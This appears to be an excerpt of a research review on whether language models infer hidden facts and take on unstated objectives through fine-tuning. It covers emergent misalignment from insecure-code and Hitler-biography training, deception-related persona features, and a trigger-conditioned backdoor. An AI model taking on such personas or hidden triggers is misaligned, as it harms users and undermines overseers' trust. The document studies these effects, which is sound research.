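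|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Hidden cities, functions, coins | Mixture of Functions | A period or identity (archaic bird names, Hitler's biography) |
| Preference | Attribute weights of Macbeth and other characters | – | Risky choices, the word game |

Macbeth's attribute weights differ from a hidden city in only one of these respects. They are preferences, but they still belong to a name that appears in the training examples. The results closely resemble those for functions. The models that Plunkett and colleagues trained could state what they had learned, but less accurately than they could use it. Atkinson and colleagues therefore treat such reports as out-of-context reasoning. As far as these experiments show, inferring a preference differs little from inferring a fact when the preference is someone else's.

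In the Mixture of Functions task, the hidden fact has no name. GPT-3.5 predicted the outputs almost perfectly but usually couldn't pick out the two functions. This suggests that a name helps a model state what it has learned, although models trained on risky choices describe them easily without one. The difficulty of the question may matter more, since the model had to identify exactly two functions out of five, whereas "risk" is a one-word answer.

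Mixture of Functions is also hard to classify, because part of it concerns the model's own trained behaviour. *Connecting the Dots* included a question asking the model to list all functions "that you could compute in this task". The task may therefore have as much in common with the experiments on risky choices as with those on hidden cities.

The experiments on facts about the assistant are the most informative. Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on harmless answers that matched Hitler's biography. The examples had one fact in common, the speaker's identity, but the trained model also gave harmful answers unlike anything in them. Learning a fact about the assistant's identity can therefore lead a model to take on objectives, which nobody would expect from learning that City 50337 is Paris.

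These mixed cases suggest that whether the latent variable belongs to the assistant matters more than whether it is a fact or a preference. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models, amounts of data and kinds of question.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, come closer to changing only who expresses the content. They studied models that become broadly harmful after narrow training, and searched a million web documents for text related to the features responsible. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models harmful, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. The assistant was the speaker only in the questions and answers. However, the questions and answers were also synthetic, while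 people wrote the documents, so the speaker was not the only difference.

### The same change inside the model

The best evidence for a single ability comes from steering vectors. Wang and colleagues taught one model a hidden city, a hidden function or a preference for risk by training a separate vector for each, and Bozoukov and colleagues did the same for insecure code and the word game. This fits the hypothesis that fine-tuning activates a concept the model already has, which can be a place or a preference.

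For each of the three tasks that Wang and colleagues studied, their LoRA adapters added nearly the same direction everywhere, even in text that contained no label. This weakens one objection to treating the two abilities as the same, which is that the vectors for cities and functions act only on the label's tokens, while the vector for risk is a general shift. Wang and colleagues chose where to apply those vectors, and the adapters had no such restriction.

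A general shift could work for a city because each of these adapters had only one hidden city or function to learn. The GPT-3.5 models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities at once. No single shift could make one label mean Paris and another mean Lagos, so those models must have connected each city to its own label. Models that learn the tastes of 100 characters must do something similar. So whether a change is specific or general may depend on how many latent variables the data contain rather than on whether those variables are facts or preferences.

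The best layer for training also differs between tasks, but these differences are no evidence that facts belong in one part of a model and objectives in another. Wang and colleagues found that the best layer was much later for risk than for a function. However, it also varies widely among objectives. Bozoukov and colleagues got their best results at layer 19 for risk, layer 16 for the word game and layer 6 for insecure code, though their models differed in depth, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

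The vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, but this doesn't show that inferring a fact and taking on an objective are different abilities. The comparison was between risk and insecure code, which are both objectives. If different directions meant different abilities, learning to favor risk and learning to write insecure code would also be different abilities. It would be surprising if "Tokyo" and "caution" had the same direction, since they are different concepts.

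The remaining, more serious objection is that when Wang and colleagues used the same model for each task and trained adapters in every layer, the model could describe its attitude to risk but could answer almost nothing about hidden cities and functions. But this shows only that the tasks respond differently to one way of training. Training a single layer worked to some extent for all of them.

Fine-tuning can therefore make the same kind of change in both cases, but this kind is so broad that the two changes may have nothing else in common, just as two one-line edits to a computer program can be otherwise unrelated.

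### Strengthening a trait without inferring anything

A model might also come to take risks without inferring an objective. If it already has some tendency to take risks, which affects many of its answers, each training example could make that tendency a little stronger until the model takes risks in most situations and describes itself as risk-seeking. This wouldn't require the model to work out what the examples have in common.

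If this is right, the experiments on risk and insecure code show which behaviours are connected inside a model, but they provide little evidence about its ability to infer an objective. Betley and colleagues left this possibility open, writing that a model's behaviour and its self-description might simply be "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*).

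Vetter and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they compared four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a model's activations into simpler features. The fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters people use to bypass a model's safety training. It weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made as many as 62% of its answers harmful.

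So fine-tuning works at least partly through traits that a model already has. But that doesn't rule out inference, because a model that had inferred from its training data that it was playing a villain would presumably show stronger villain features too.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to distinguish two such explanations in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. On the "inference" account, the model treats bad answers in the training data as evidence about who wrote them. On the "accumulation" account, the wider changes are a side effect of training, because some directions that help with the narrow task also affect other behaviour.

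Nadaf first looked for a representation of the speaker in the model before any harmful training. He ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The answers were identical, so any difference in their activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects shared a small set of directions. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions left it at 27.5%. Blocking the shared directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data.

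This result is compatible with both inference and strengthening. To draw conclusions about a writer, a model needs some way to represent writers, and training can only strengthen a trait the model already has.

Nadaf tested the question more directly by comparing training on insecure code with training on identical code presented as teaching material, a framing that suggests a more innocent writer. The first training step on the insecure version pushed the model harder towards harmful answers, as the inference account predicts. But the difference was only about 7% of the push shared by both versions, and a first step on ordinary chat pushed the model towards harmful answers more than either. After 375 steps, models trained on the teaching material gave harmful answers at least as often (4.5% to 8.0%) as models trained on the insecure version (1.8% to 5.2%).

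Nadaf also spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. Bad answers on four subjects are better evidence of a bad character than the same number on one, so if the inference account is right, this should make the model more harmful. The log-probability of harmful answers rose about 13 nats more than when Nadaf merged four adapters, each trained on one subject. But that was only a tenth of the total rise, and the difference changed sign when the measure also accounted for harmless answers. These results are too mixed to decide between the accounts, and they come from a single model.

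Inferring and strengthening are also less distinct than they seem. Researchers estimate Macbeth's weights from choices by logistic regression. One way to fit the regression is to start with arbitrary weights and adjust them slightly after each choice, and this procedure clearly infers the weights. If fine-tuning adjusts the links between "Macbeth" and each attribute in a similar way, it infers Macbeth's tastes by strengthening associations.

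The important question is whether the result depends on what the examples jointly imply. Macbeth's weights are good evidence that it can, because they are random and the model has no existing trait that could supply them. The risky choices can't provide such evidence because they require hardly any combining of examples.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes a test of whether training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to prefer certain sports teams would change its politics. This might happen if models readily inferred what sort of person would have a given set of preferences. One copy trained on 99 examples that gave a team from the American South as its favourite, and another trained on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. The southern copy was expected to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Instead,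 their answers to nine political questions shifted from the original model's in much the same way. For instance, both became more favourable to gun rights and to abortion.

The study suggests that the training may only have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model avoids. That would still strengthen a trait, though not the expected one. But the two copies also gave some incoherent answers, and the data may have been poor evidence of a region's politics, since states such as South Carolina are both southern and coastal. Other preferences do seem to imply an identity. For example, a taste for country music moved GPT-4.1 sharply to the right.

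### Working out which chatbot one is

*Out-of-Context Abduction*, a study from August 2025, combines the two kinds of learning. Models first learned facts about fictional chatbots. They then saw examples of one chatbot's behaviour, and the researchers tested whether they would infer that they were that chatbot. Abduction is inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it has rained. The earlier training in this study gives the model a short list of possible explanations, whereas in the experiments with cities and risky choices the model has to find one itself.

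The shortlist contained three chatbots:

- Pangolin always answers in German.
- Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", and always wrongly.
- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot. One answer recommended Pangolin to users who prefer German. They checked that the data contained no samples of the behaviour itself, so the models could not learn to imitate it directly.

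In the first experiment, the researchers put examples of one chatbot's behaviour in the prompt, as though the model had written them, and then asked the model its name and how it behaves. After one or more answers in German, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time and named each of the other chatbots less than 1% of the time. It failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl from their examples, and answers full of vowels made it less likely to call itself Axolotl than it was with no examples. GPT-4o-mini did not reliably identify any of the three.

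After fine-tuning on data that described Pangolin only as a chatbot users could talk to, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before it saw any examples. The original model never did. The assistant can therefore apply a fact about a named entity to itself without any evidence that the two are the same. If preferences carry over in the same way, models trained on Macbeth's choices might give advice that reflects Macbeth's tastes.

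In the second experiment, the researchers trained the models on the examples of behaviour too, fine-tuning them to behave like Axolotl in seven rounds of 50 examples each. In the first round, 30% to 40% of the words in each answer began with a vowel, and the share rose to at least 90% in the last. The examples never mentioned Axolotl. A control model went through the same seven rounds without having learned about the chatbots.

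Knowing about the chatbots made GPT-4o learn the behaviour faster. After four rounds, half the words in its answers began with a vowel, and the control model took seven rounds to reach that level. GPT-4o-mini learned no faster than its control.

The researchers asked GPT-4o for its name after each round to test whether it had worked out which chatbot it was. It called itself Axolotl more often than before the rounds began, but only up to the fifth round. It did not use that name more often than the others until the third round, and its behaviour did not clearly differ from the control model's until the fourth. All the signs the researchers sought therefore appeared together only after the fourth and fifth rounds.

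The timing also fits their explanation poorly. GPT-4o's tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked after the second round and then mostly declined, while its behaviour changed sharply only from the fourth round. If the model behaved like Axolotl because it had inferred that it was Axolotl, the two changes should have appeared together. The researchers suggest that later training may have erased what it had learned about the chatbots, but then it is unclear why its advantage over the control model persisted.

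A simpler explanation is that training on hundreds of descriptions of a chatbot that uses words beginning with vowels made the behaviour easier to learn, regardless of the name the model associated with itself. The control model had not been trained on any such descriptions. A better control would be trained on descriptions of the same behaviour that either mention no chatbot or attribute the behaviour to a character that the assistant could not be.

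The researchers propose two mechanisms. The model may first recognise the behaviour and then recall which chatbot has it, or training may have linked the name and the description so closely that activating one activates the other. They point out that only the first would let a model answer questions such as which chatbot could not have written the examples, or whether it is named after an amphibian, but they did not ask any such questions.

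The study shows that facts a model has learned can affect how quickly it takes on a behaviour, so the two kinds of learning are not independent, but it doesn't show that they are the same ability. Each experiment succeeded with only one chatbot, and it was a different one each time. Axolotl's use of words that begin with vowels is also a quirk of style, not a goal, although the researchers describe the chatbot's identity as the "training objective".

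### Do they succeed and fail together?

If inferring facts and taking on objectives were one ability, models that did well at one should generally do well at the other. Researchers have seldom tested both on the same models, so there is little direct evidence. Copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining differed in how well they could name hidden cities and in how harmful they became after training on insecure code. But this doesn't show whether the copies that were better at naming cities also became more harmful.

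Wang and colleagues' results with adapters in every layer are the clearest case of models taking on an unstated objective but failing to infer a hidden fact. But the objective, which concerned risk, was also the easier task, so the difference in difficulty could explain the result even if both tasks use the same ability. The case for two abilities would be stronger if other models could infer difficult facts but not take on easy objectives.

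Roughly the reverse pattern also appears in the same study. With an adapter in a single layer, the model could answer questions about a hidden function, but a model trained to gamble only after a trigger could not report that it had a trigger. So models can fail with both facts and preferences, and they seem to fail on the harder task.

Plunkett and colleagues tested the same releases of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini as *Out-of-Context Abduction*, which allows another comparison. GPT-4o-mini was nearly as good as GPT-4o at reporting the characters' tastes, but only GPT-4o showed any sign of working out which chatbot it was. Reporting a named character's preferences and inferring one's own identity may therefore make different demands on a model. But GPT-4o succeeded with only some of the chatbots, so a small difference between the models could have produced this result.

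There is better evidence for a difference between using a latent variable and stating it than for a difference between inferring facts and taking on objectives. Atkinson and colleagues trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the choices of invented characters. All five learned to choose well, and their learned weights correlated with the true ones at about .9, but only the largest began to report those weights. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were negatively correlated with their choices, so these models tended to describe the opposite of what they did, which Atkinson and colleagues can't explain. The same difference between using and stating appears with facts, as in Mixture of Functions.
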